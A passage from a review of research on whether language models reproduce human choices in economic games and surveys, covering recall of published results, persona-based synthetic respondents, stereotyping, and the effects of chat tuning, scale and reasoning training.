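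Newer models may have learned the published results of these experiments. In SILICA, the Wasserstein distance between Qwen3-32B's requests and the students' was about 0.6 shekels, compared with 5.7 for Qwen3-4B. The larger model may reason through more steps, or it may have learned more of the published results, and we can't tell which from its score in the original game.

### Teo's account of people and models

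*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* offers a general explanation for the differences between models and people. In it, Teo (2026) starts from the idea that people cannot fully calculate the best choice in most games, so they rely on shortcuts. He writes a person's choice as

$$y_{\text{human}} = y_{\text{strategic}} + \delta$$

Here $y_{\text{strategic}}$ is the choice that standard theory prescribes, and $\delta$ is the systematic deviation that comes from limited reasoning. A language model can recall the textbook solution to a famous game without calculating it, in which case its $\delta$ should be close to zero. In this account, making models more capable would not make them more human, because they lack the limits that shape human choices.

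The guessing game fits this well, since models choose closer to the theoretical solution than people do. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit, because the theoretical solution for a single round is not to cooperate, and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did. Models that give half in the dictator game are also further from the theoretical solution than people are. Teo himself lists several findings of this kind.

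Under Teo's definition, the prescribed choice doesn't have to be the self-interested one. If a researcher can pick the standard after seeing what the models do, no result can contradict the theory. The theory would be easier to test if Teo named the prescribed choice for each game in advance.

Foster's matching game is a more direct test because its textbook solution is clear. When one player's prize for an option grows, that player should still choose it half the time, because the right mix depends only on the opponent's prizes. But people chose the large prize almost every time, and so did the six models when they reasoned. In all 48 replies that Foster sampled from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and, in the opponent's role, Claude Haiku 5.5, the model worked out the textbook mix but then chose a single option.

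The models may have been unable to play the textbook mix, because each reply had to be one choice and they are poor at randomising. When Foster offered them a random number generator, Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in almost every game and GPT-6 Luna in most of them. Both came close to the textbook mix, as Teo would expect. Gemma 4 used the generator in only 7% of games with unequal prizes and kept choosing the larger prize. Foster's experiment supports Teo for some models and not for others. It can't rule out that Gemma 4 was copying people, because the human results were published in 2001.

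Teo adds that reasoning models calculate, but within limits set by computing power and the length of text they can handle, rather than by human attention or memory. R1-Distill's choices in the ultimatum game would fit this account, but they would also fit any theory in which a model that works through the payoffs gets them right. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points instead of 40, which doesn't fit either half of the account, because the model neither calculated the best choice nor copied the way people play.

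### Games that nobody has played before

Teo proposes a stricter test but has not run it. A researcher would invent a game and, before any model plays it, check that its payoffs and names do not appear in the main public collections of training text. People and models would then play under the same conditions. Teo predicts that in this new game models will also deviate from the theoretical choice, but differently from people. For example, rewording the game should change the models' deviations more than people's, and in a repeated game people's choices should depend on their own previous choices, while models' should not. If the two sets of deviations look alike, his explanation is wrong.

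Bin Tareaf describes SILICA as carrying out this proposal, but its altered games still closely resemble famous ones. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) came closer to a test on new games. They varied the rules of the 11–20 game to create 883,320 games, some cooperative and some in which one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each.

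Months before creating these games, the researchers had written prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning and chosen the mix that best matched known human results. In the average game, GPT-4o with this mix gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as it did without special instructions. It also gave them 1.38 times as much probability as the theoretical equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited human reasoning.

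Four more new games provide better evidence against simple recall. In some of them, the prompted GPT-4o predicted people's choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's published results did. A model that only repeated those results could not have done that, so GPT-4o must have adapted something it had learned to the new rules, though it needed the right instructions to do so.

The random draw also keeps memorised games from making a model look more accurate than it is, which a search of the training data cannot do. Suppose a model has memorised 50 of 1,000 possible games and predicts people's choices correctly in 90% of those but in only 50% of the rest, so its true accuracy is 52%. A researcher who tests it on the 50 memorised games will report 90%, while a random sample will give about 52% on average, because it includes memorised games in their true proportion. Hullman and colleagues explain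 that the estimate is therefore valid even if some games have leaked, but only for the set of games from which the researcher drew the sample. Manning and Horton's result applies to their 883,320 games, and not to, for example, how people divide money with a stranger.

Other researchers can now reuse this kind of data. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses 596 variants of the 11–20 game to develop its simulations and reserves 884 others, with 2,502 human choices, to test them. But later models may train on such choices once they are public, so researchers will have to keep creating new games and collecting new human choices.

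## Giving models personas to recover differences between people

People play the same game differently partly because they bring different values, incomes and habits to it. A model that answers the same prompt many times has no such differences. Researchers can try to add them by describing a different person in each prompt. They might write a thousand personas, such as a 47-year-old woman in a small Polish town who cares a great deal about equality, and collect one answer for each. If the model has learned how such people choose, its answers should vary as people's do.

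Personas can reproduce the average or the spread of people's choices and still get individuals wrong. Suppose Anna and Ben give nothing in a €10 dictator game, while Carla and David give €5. Four synthetic respondents, each a model given one of these people's descriptions, might all give €2.50, which matches the average but not the spread. They might instead give €5 as Anna and Ben and nothing as Carla and David, which matches both the average and the spread but is wrong for every individual. That error may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know how gifts vary, but it invalidates any study of who gives more.

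### 14,000 people and their synthetic counterparts

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested all three at once. They drew 500 respondents from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and built a persona for each respondent. Every persona listed 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and ratings of 21 values, such as following traditions or caring for nature. All of these were the person's own survey answers, so no model wrote any part of a persona. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini then took on each persona and answered 15 other survey questions, on subjects from trust to religion. The study compared their answers with the real person's.

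To measure how strongly a persona determines an answer, the researchers fitted regressions that predict each answer from the 31 attributes, separately for people and for each model, and tested them on respondents left out of the fitting. On average, the attributes predicted 19% of the variation in people's answers ($R^2$ = 0.19), compared with 70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5 mini.

A model whose answers hardly vary could get a high $R^2$ simply because there is little to predict. The main measure therefore puts the result on the human scale:

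$$\text{explained variance} = R^2 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{model answers})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{human answers})}$$

If a model's answers to a question have half the variance of people's answers, and the attributes predict 80% of the model's variance, the variance they explain equals 40% of the total variance in people's answers. That is about twice what the attributes explain in people's answers, even though the model's answers vary less overall.

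| Average over 15 questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance (people = 1) | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective dimensions | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

A persona determines a synthetic respondent's answers far more tightly than the same traits determine real people's, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. This doesn't always occur together with a narrow spread of answers. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona-driven variation in each model's answers was 1.22 times the total variation among people, whose own attributes explained only 0.23 of that total. On interest in politics, by contrast, 89% of GPT-5 mini's answers and 80% of Gemini's were "quite interested", compared with 33% of people's. Only about one synthetic respondent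 in a thousand was not at all interested, compared with a fifth of people.

Real survey answers are also affected by mistakes and passing moods, which no list of attributes could predict. But this noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the whole gap between people and GPT-5 mini.

The personas, which gave 31 true facts about each person, didn't correct the averages either. On a typical question, a model's average answer was about half a human standard deviation from the human average (0.44 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 mini). Compared with the people they represented, both models' synthetic respondents reported more interest in politics, more responsibility for the climate and less support for obedience.

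### Closer to the type than to the person

Each synthetic respondent's answers correlated only weakly with those of the person it was based on, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5 mini. The shared variation, which is the square of the correlation, was only 7% to 8%. The regression used the same attributes and reached a correlation of 0.44 with the answers of people it had not seen, so the personas contained more information than the models' answers reflected. Unlike the models, though, the regression was fitted to other people's answers to the same questions.

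The regression's prediction also estimates the average answer among people with a given profile. The models' answers correlated with this estimate at 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. Suchecki and Florès conclude that a model answers much as a typical person with the profile would, rather than as a particular individual would.

Their other evidence for this is weaker. After they removed each model's level shift, its answers were closer to the expected ones than people's were, with an average squared distance of 0.59 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-5 mini, against 0.81 for people. But people's answers also depend on everything the persona leaves out, so they are bound to differ from the expected ones. A program that gave the human average for every persona would score about 0.2, better than either model. The models do worse partly because they exaggerate some differences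 between profiles. For example, when the expected answer on trusting other people rose by one point, Gemini's rose by two.

The last row of the table concerns how answers to different questions go together. The measure is the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is an eigenvalue of the table of correlations between the questions, which measures the variation along one independent pattern of answers. With just two questions that correlate at $r$, the ratio is $2/(1+r^2)$. It is 2 if the answers are unrelated, 1.6 if they correlate at 0.5, and 1 if they correlate perfectly. For the 15 survey questions, people's answers followed nearly ten independent patterns and the models' about five. A market researcher who used the models to look for types of customer would therefore find customers who differ in far fewer ways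 than real ones do. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, so their answers couldn't have been influenced by earlier ones.

Running the same persona again doesn't restore the missing variety. GPT-5 mini answered all the questions three times for each of 1,000 of the personas, and any two answers from the same persona to the same question matched 70.5% of the time. The variation between repeats was 0.098 on the human scale, only 12% of the 0.808 that the persona leaves unexplained among people.

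### What happens when the persona loses its main clues

Suchecki and Florès used Shapley values to divide the explained variance among the attributes. An attribute's Shapley value averages how much it improves the prediction when added to different sets of the other attributes. Country, life circumstances and personal values each accounted for roughly a third of the explained variance in people's choices. For GPT-5 mini, personal values accounted for 70% and country for 9%.

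The value closest in meaning to the question often dominated. On personal responsibility for climate change, the rating for "caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 62% of the explained variation in GPT-5 mini's answers and 25% in people's. For people, country accounted for more than that rating did, at 32%.

These are only correlations, so the researchers also ran a masking experiment. For each question, they took the three attributes that mattered most for GPT-5 mini's answers and withheld them from 1,000 personas. In one version they deleted the three lines listing these attributes. In another they kept the lines but replaced the values with "not recorded", in case shortening the prompt itself affected the answers.

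Explained variance fell by about half in both versions, from 0.427 to 0.230 with the lines deleted and to 0.219 with the values hidden. The other 28 attributes gained some influence, but offset only 14% to 19% of the loss. In an earlier run that removed just the top attribute, the second-ranked attribute became the top one on 13 of the 15 questions.

With less to go on, the model might have given more scattered answers. Instead, the share of the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%. When the prompts left out household income, health and main activity, answers about life satisfaction kept only around a fifth of their variance. Nothing in these answers would alert a researcher that the persona lacked the facts that mattered. (The prompts demanded one of the listed answers and nothing else, though, so the model had little opportunity to express doubt.)

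The exact weights may not carry over to other prompts. The values always came last in the persona, right before the question, which could have increased their influence. The answer options stayed in one order, all prompts were in English, and the prompt called each persona a "consumer" even when the question was about politics. Both models date from 2025. Florès runs a company that sells synthetic samples, so he has no obvious commercial reason to conclude that they cannot stand in for individuals.

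### Longer descriptions and digital twins

One way to give the model more information is to build a digital twin, a synthetic respondent based on a long record of one person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies of twins built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and intentions to share misinformation, the average correlation between twin and person was 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without personal information.

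According to Suchecki and Florès, twins in that study scored 0.748 for accuracy when given the full record and 0.746 when given only demographic facts. Accuracy can be this high even when correlation is very low. If most people answer 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale, a twin that always answers 4 will usually be close, but its answers won't distinguish one person from another.

The kind of information may matter more than the amount. Suchecki and Florès cite work by Park and colleagues in which agents built from two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers better than agents built from demographics.

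Differences between groups are easier to recover than differences between individuals. In another study they cite, adding a country label to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, while the match with individuals remained negligible. A third study compared models with 67,201 people in 74 countries on economic preferences and found that the models reproduced most of the demographic differences but only about half of the cultural ones. Capra, Gonzalez-Bonorino and Pantoja, whose abstract appears in the American Economic Association's *Large Language Models in Experimental Economics* (2026), report that "synthetic cultural agents" in dictator and ultimatum games qualitatively resembled the real populations for which data exist, though such a resemblance doesn't rule out large differences in the averages.

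### Personas in economic games

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), which introduced the term "homo silicus", already used personas in simple dictator games. The model's choices were quite different from those of human players when it had no persona, but fitted the persona when it was given one. The paper compared the choices made with a persona to those a perfect follower of that persona would make, so the experiment shows that models follow such instructions, but not that their choices resemble those of real people.

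In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 53 people, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. Several models played a $10 trust game as these people. GPT-4 sent $6.9 on average, close to the human $6.0. In a second version, the recipient still got three times the amount sent but could not return any. People gave $3.6 in this version, and GPT-4 gave $6.3.

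Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 anticipates a return as people do, and that its trust behaviour is highly aligned with theirs. The prospect of a return did raise the amount sent by both, but by $2.4 for people and only $0.6 for GPT-4. A study with only the first version would have missed a $2.7 gap between GPT-4 and people in the second. Personas didn't guarantee variety, since the amounts sent by two of the Llama 2 models varied little from one persona to another. The 53 people were invented, so the study can't show whether the personas that sent more match real people who would send more.

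*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) varied personas and framing in the dictator game and compared several model families with people. Giving a model a human-like identity did not by itself produce human-like choices. How closely a model's choices matched people's depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, with no clear pattern, so a persona that works on one model may fail on another.

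Personality traits have given somewhat better results. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) and similar papers compare models with human studies of how traits relate to choices, such as one finding that agreeable and open people are more likely to accept an unfair ultimatum offer. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) gradually varied the strength of three traits while a model played the dictator game. As in people, gifts rose with two of the traits, including honesty-humility, and did not change with emotionality. This is evidence that a model can link a trait to the right kind of choice, but it doesn't show that a realistic mix of traits would produce a realistic mix of gifts.

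### Measured traits in the ultimatum game

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) used such a mix in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*. They based a persona on each of 1,000 Americans. Economists had measured these people's altruism, patience, dislike of inequality and other traits with real money at stake. Each persona included either all 21 measured traits or six representative ones. The models then proposed how to split 100 coins, or responded to 1,000 offers taken from a human experiment.

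The table gives the Wasserstein distance from human choices, in the study's units. The two roles involve different kinds of choice, so only the change within a role is informative.

| Model | Role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
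| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With the better set of traits, the distance fell by 58% to 69% for responders but only 14% to 33% for proposers. Without personas, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. With personas, they rejected low offers more often, and their acceptance rate rose gradually with the size of the offer, as people's does. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that responders' choices are easier to adjust because they depend directly on traits such as a dislike of inequality, whereas proposers must also predict what the responder will do.

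Gemini's largest improvement as a proposer came from a shift in its typical offer, with little added variety. Without a persona, it offered 40 coins almost every time. With a thousand different personas, its offers clustered tightly around 50, which reduced the distance from human offers because 50 is closer to what most people offer. Gemini also did better with six traits than with 21, while the other models mostly did better with 21. As with temperature, finding the best setting requires human data.

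### Overshooting the human value

Profiles can also push a model's bias beyond the human level. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) tested this with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. They offered models coin-toss gambles with a possible loss of $100. If a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain, a player accepts when the possible win is at least λ × $100.

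When told to act as a rational investor, the models showed a loss aversion (λ) of 1.12, meaning they would need a possible win of about $112 to risk losing $100. As an investor who finds losses especially painful, they had a λ of 3.00 and would need $300. The human benchmark is 2.25, or $225. Yee and Koh count this as strong validation, which they define as a value within 20% of the human one, but the loss-averse profile overshot by a third. They did show that the human value lies between the two profiles.

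A researcher could get an average loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 by making 40% of the simulated investors rational and 60% loss-averse, but no investor in this population would have a value near 2.25.

Personas barely changed some tendencies. Investors often sell winning shares too early and hold on to losing ones. On Yee and Koh's measure of this habit, the human benchmark is 1.60, but the models scored 0.06 with the rational profile and only 0.21 with the most effective other profile.

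### When the persona becomes a stereotype

Overshooting is more harmful when the persona describes a social group. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, had six models write personas for people of different genders, ethnic groups or political views, 100 for each. The models then made decisions as these personas, such as whether to leave home before a possible flood or whether to join a protest that a safety organization had advised against. Three kinds of group and four decisions gave twelve comparisons.

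GPT-4o's choices differed significantly between persona groups in 11 of the 12. In the protest scenario, 99 of 100 Asian personas followed the advice to stay away, while none of the Black or Native American personas did. 198 of 200 conservative personas chose to train as a plumber rather than an astronaut, while 124 of 200 liberal personas chose astronaut.

The researchers asked GPT-4o directly to guess a person's group from a decision the person had made, and it showed a significant bias in only one of the twelve cases. Checking a model for stereotypes only by asking about them may therefore miss biases that appear in its personas. But the direct question isn't quite equivalent to the persona test, because it allowed the answer "unknown". A model that always gives that answer shows no bias on the direct question, however its personas behave.

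Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices with the six predictions they could find in studies of real people, such as that women evacuate more often than men, and all six matched in direction. They describe the models' differences as markedly amplified, although they had no human data from the same scenarios and acknowledge that they could not compare sizes. Still, a 99 to 0 split between two ethnic groups seems very unlikely in a human sample.

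Much of the stereotyping seems to have entered when the model wrote the personas. The instructions asked it to describe, for instance, how likely the person was to evacuate. When the researchers dropped that request, or used only a name and a group label, GPT-4o's gender and ethnic differences in the flood scenario were no longer significant. The political differences showed no such clear pattern. It is safer to fill the persona with facts about real people, as Suchecki and Florès did, without asking a model what those people would do.

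A lack of group differences isn't necessarily a good sign either. GPT-3 showed significant differences in only two of the twelve cases, mainly because most of its personas made the same decision whatever their description.

A persona can remove a level shift and add a stereotype at the same time, as in a hypothetical dictator game with two groups of equal size.

| | Group A gives | Group B gives | Overall average | Difference |
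|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 31% | 28% | 6 points |
| Model without personas | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Model with persona set 1 | 26% | 30% | 28% | 4 points |
| Model with persona set 2 | 10% | 46% | 28% | 36 points |

Both sets of personas remove the 22-point level shift, so a researcher who looked only at the overall average would accept either. But the second set makes the groups differ six times as much as they really do. It also produces a wider spread, which the researcher could easily mistake for the human variety that the model lacked before.

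The successes and failures may well have the same cause. The models give great weight to whatever in the persona is closest to the question. That helped Kitadai and colleagues' responders, because a dislike of inequality does lead people to reject low offers. On the question about obedience, it led the models to greatly exaggerate how much people who value following rules differ from others. Measured traits that bear directly on the choice are therefore the best candidates for correcting a level shift, but their effects are also the easiest to exaggerate. Group labels are riskier, because they are usually weak predictors of any one person's decision.

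Only human data can show which of the two has happened, and the minimum needed is the average for each group. Checking individuals requires the same people to supply the traits and play the game. Kitadai and colleagues took traits from one group of people and ultimatum results from another, so even a perfect match between the distributions of the personas' results and the human results could not have shown that the right personas rejected the low offers.

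## Where the biases come from: pretraining, chat tuning and scale

Researchers who call a bias "inherent" to a language model can mean at least four things, and each needs its own experiment. They can mean that the base model learned the bias during pretraining (its initial training on text), that chat tuning added it, that it persists under any wording of the prompt, or that all language models share it.

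| Meaning of "inherent" | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|
| Present in the base model | Give the base model the same task and prompts |
| Added by tuning | Compare a base model with tuned versions of that same model |
| Stable across prompts | Vary the order, labels and wording |
| Shared by all models | Give the same task to many unrelated models |

A bias can be inherent in one sense and not in another. Models from many companies choose even splits, for instance, but only Grok 4.20 contributed nearly everything it had, and it largely stopped doing so after one rewording.

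### Llama 3.1 before and after chat tuning

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the omission bias and the lean towards "no". They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat-tuned version, and Centaur, which researchers had trained further on about 10 million of people's choices in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat-tuned version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur did not.

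Centaur also had extra training, so extra training alone can't explain the biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the cause was training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

The base model's apparent lack of bias may mean only that its answers barely depend on the question. A model that answers "yes" half the time to every question would show no omission bias and no yes–no bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' survey answers were split almost evenly among the options, whatever the question, once they had averaged over the order of the options.

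Huang's curve shows how indecision can hide a bias. In the earlier example, reversing the question moved a neutral model's support for an action from 27% to 73%. If the model's answers changed ten times as gradually with its stance, the same bias would move its support only from 47.5% to 52.5%. Chat tuning could therefore reveal a bias that the base model already had, just by making its answers more decisive. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that the base model's answers differ clearly from one dilemma to another.

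If the lean towards "no" comes from the printed word or its position, as Huang found in several Claude models, Study 4 would still show that chat tuning changed Llama's answers, but not that it made Llama more disapproving. Maier's explanation would also fit less well, because people who rate a chatbot's replies may reward caution but have less obvious reason to reward the word "no".

Chat tuning does not always have this effect. GPT-4o did not lean towards "no" in Cheung and colleagues' own experiments. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), the first version of the study described earlier, found that reversing the question had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning (0.91 out of a maximum of 1) and almost none on GPT-5.6 Luna, though both are chat-tuned. The cause is therefore more likely to be how particular companies tune their models than chat tuning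 in general.

The omission bias may also explain some of the models' apparent altruism. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, some dilemmas were about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. If the two kinds of dilemma were equally common, the models would choose the altruistic option about 25 percentage points more often than people, entirely because of the dilemmas where helping meant changing nothing. If chat tuning produced the omission bias, it probably produced this difference too.

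### Swapping the tuning data

The idea that tuning adds biases predates Study 4. *Instructed to Bias*, by Itay Itzhak and colleagues (*Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2024), reported that models tuned to follow instructions had stronger cognitive biases than their base models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), by three of the same researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, shifted the emphasis and traced biases mainly to the base model.

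The researchers swapped the tuning data between two base models, a method they call cross-tuning. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because both have public training data and because some of their biases go in opposite directions after tuning. OLMo is usually tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

The researchers first tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan, the usual data for each model. They did this three times per model, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the training examples and some of the starting values. This showed how much a bias can vary by chance. They then swapped the two datasets and again used three seeds per model, for a total of twelve tuned models.

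They tested every model for 32 cognitive biases by asking questions with and without something that might bias the answer. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked the model how much to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the average answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Each model then had a profile of 32 scores. If the tuning data determines the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar profiles, and if pretraining determines them, models with the same base should. The table gives the average distances between profiles and the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart.

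| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |
| Tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |

The base model clearly mattered more than the choice between these two datasets. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers. But a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Profiles from different base models were only 12% further apart than profiles from the same one, so much of the variation comes from other sources, including chance. "Pretraining" is also an imprecise name for the cause, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text.

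This is consistent with Study 4, which compares tuned models with untuned ones. The swap compares only two kinds of tuning, because all twelve models were tuned. If both datasets had raised every model's omission bias by 0.5, the models would still group by base model.

Itzhak and colleagues' own figures for the original models show both patterns. The certainty effect is a stronger preference for a sure outcome over a gamble than the odds justify. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

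| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Both base models showed almost no belief bias on invalid arguments, while both tuned models showed a strong one, as Cheung and colleagues found in Llama. On valid arguments, tuning pushed the two models in opposite directions. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores on this bias and the certainty effect, and most T5 models still had positive scores. Tuning seems to have brought out these biases, while the base model determined their direction.

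The two studies also measured different things. Most of the 32 biases are errors of individual judgement, and a model could get its anchoring from pretraining and its lean towards "no" from tuning. Giving Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas to the cross-tuned models would test this directly.

### Which version predicts people better?

Larger studies have compared how well base and tuned models predict what people did. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. They gave each model the transcript of a person's session and recorded the probability $p$ it assigned to each response the person gave. A model's score is the average of $-\ln p$, so a lower score means better predictions.

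Overconfidence worsens this score. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a model that gives those probabilities scores 0.61, while one that gives A 99% scores a worse 1.39, although both name A as the likelier choice. Tuned models could therefore do worse just because their answers vary too little. To check this, Binz and colleagues counted how often each model's most probable response was the right one. Tuned models did worse on that measure too, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain their worse scores.

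Base models beat their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small but have grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

The average gap also varies with the kind of experiment, from 0.06 for economic games to 0.18 for experiments on language, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. But tuning can also improve predictions. Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, on tasks that were new to it.

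*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted 10,050 human decisions in economic games (bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games). The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The base model was also the better predictor about five times as often as the tuned model when both received the same plain text, so the chat format doesn't explain the difference.

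The result reversed in games that people play only once. Tuned models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models in these games, and about twice as often for choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the repeated games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches models what people approve of, or what theory recommends. That predicts first moves fairly well, but not the retaliation and returned favours that develop later. This would fit the earlier finding that models often fail to adjust as a game goes on.

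A count of wins doesn't measure how much better one model is than another, so this result is compatible with the small average gap Binz and colleagues found for economic games. The people in Shapira and colleagues' repeated games played against language models or strategies derived from one, which may have affected their behavior.

Correlation also ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If people cooperate 20% of the time in one situation and 60% in another, a model that predicts 50% and 90% correlates perfectly with their behavior despite being 30 points too high both times. The study therefore can't show whether tuning makes models too generous. It does suggest that switching to a base model should improve predictions of repeated play, but might worsen them for a single dictator or ultimatum game.

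### Does scale make models more human?

In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues tested several families of language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as how much risk to accept. But on questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is, they often gave the rational answer where people tend to make mistakes.

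A model whose choices become as loss-averse as people's moves towards the human baseline and away from the rational benchmark. If a model instead stops making human errors about probability, it moves closer to the rational benchmark and further from the human baseline. Newer versions usually differ from older ones in their data and tuning, so a trend across versions may not be an effect of size.

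Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, isolated scale more carefully. They tested 85 base models with the same architecture (Qwen3's) and the same source of training text, but different amounts of computation. For each task they fitted

$$\log L = \beta \log C + \alpha$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $C$ is the computation used in training and $\beta$ is the rate of improvement. If $\beta$ is −0.1, for example, ten times the computation reduces the error by about 21%. The fit was close for all three kinds of data: psychology experiments, an international values survey and a long-running study of Americans' lives. The researchers then used 35 larger base models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate what such improvements mean for accuracy.

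Performance on most tasks improved with scale, but the paper's summary lists human biases such as risk aversion as an exception. The evidence for that exception is narrower than the summary suggests. In one psychology task, prediction error did not fall as computation increased. In seven others, including some on risky choice, lower error was only weakly related to accuracy.

Ziems and colleagues examined five of the weakest tasks further by training models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on human choices. Larger models did not do significantly better on four of them, one of which tested risky choice. They did better on two comparison tasks, so the training itself worked. A task's general subject did not predict whether scale would help. The results show that scale does not help on particular tasks, but they do not show that this is true of cognitive biases as a class.

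Ziems and colleagues' results can still be reconciled with those of Bini and colleagues. Ziems and colleagues used only base models and scored them on how well they predicted people's choices, so a trend that comes from tuning would not appear in their data. Many of their psychology tasks also involve learning which of several options pays best, which has little to do with sharing money.

There is little evidence that larger models choose more like humans in social games. In Bin Tareaf's 11–20 game, the Qwen3 models came closer to the human distribution with each increase in size, though recall of the published results could partly explain this. No other outcome improved with every increase. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, went up and down across the same four sizes. In moral dilemmas, Huang found that neither size nor release date predicted how strongly the format affected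 a model's answers.

### Reasoning training and free-riding

Reasoning models have extra training in working through a problem before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether such models cooperate less, using a public goods game that Gürerk and colleagues had run with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool, which was again multiplied by 1.6.

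In the group with sanctions, players had 20 more tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent could add 1 to another player's earnings or remove 3. In the table, a player free-rides in a round if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People* | *18.3* | *–* | *93% by the end* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
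| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
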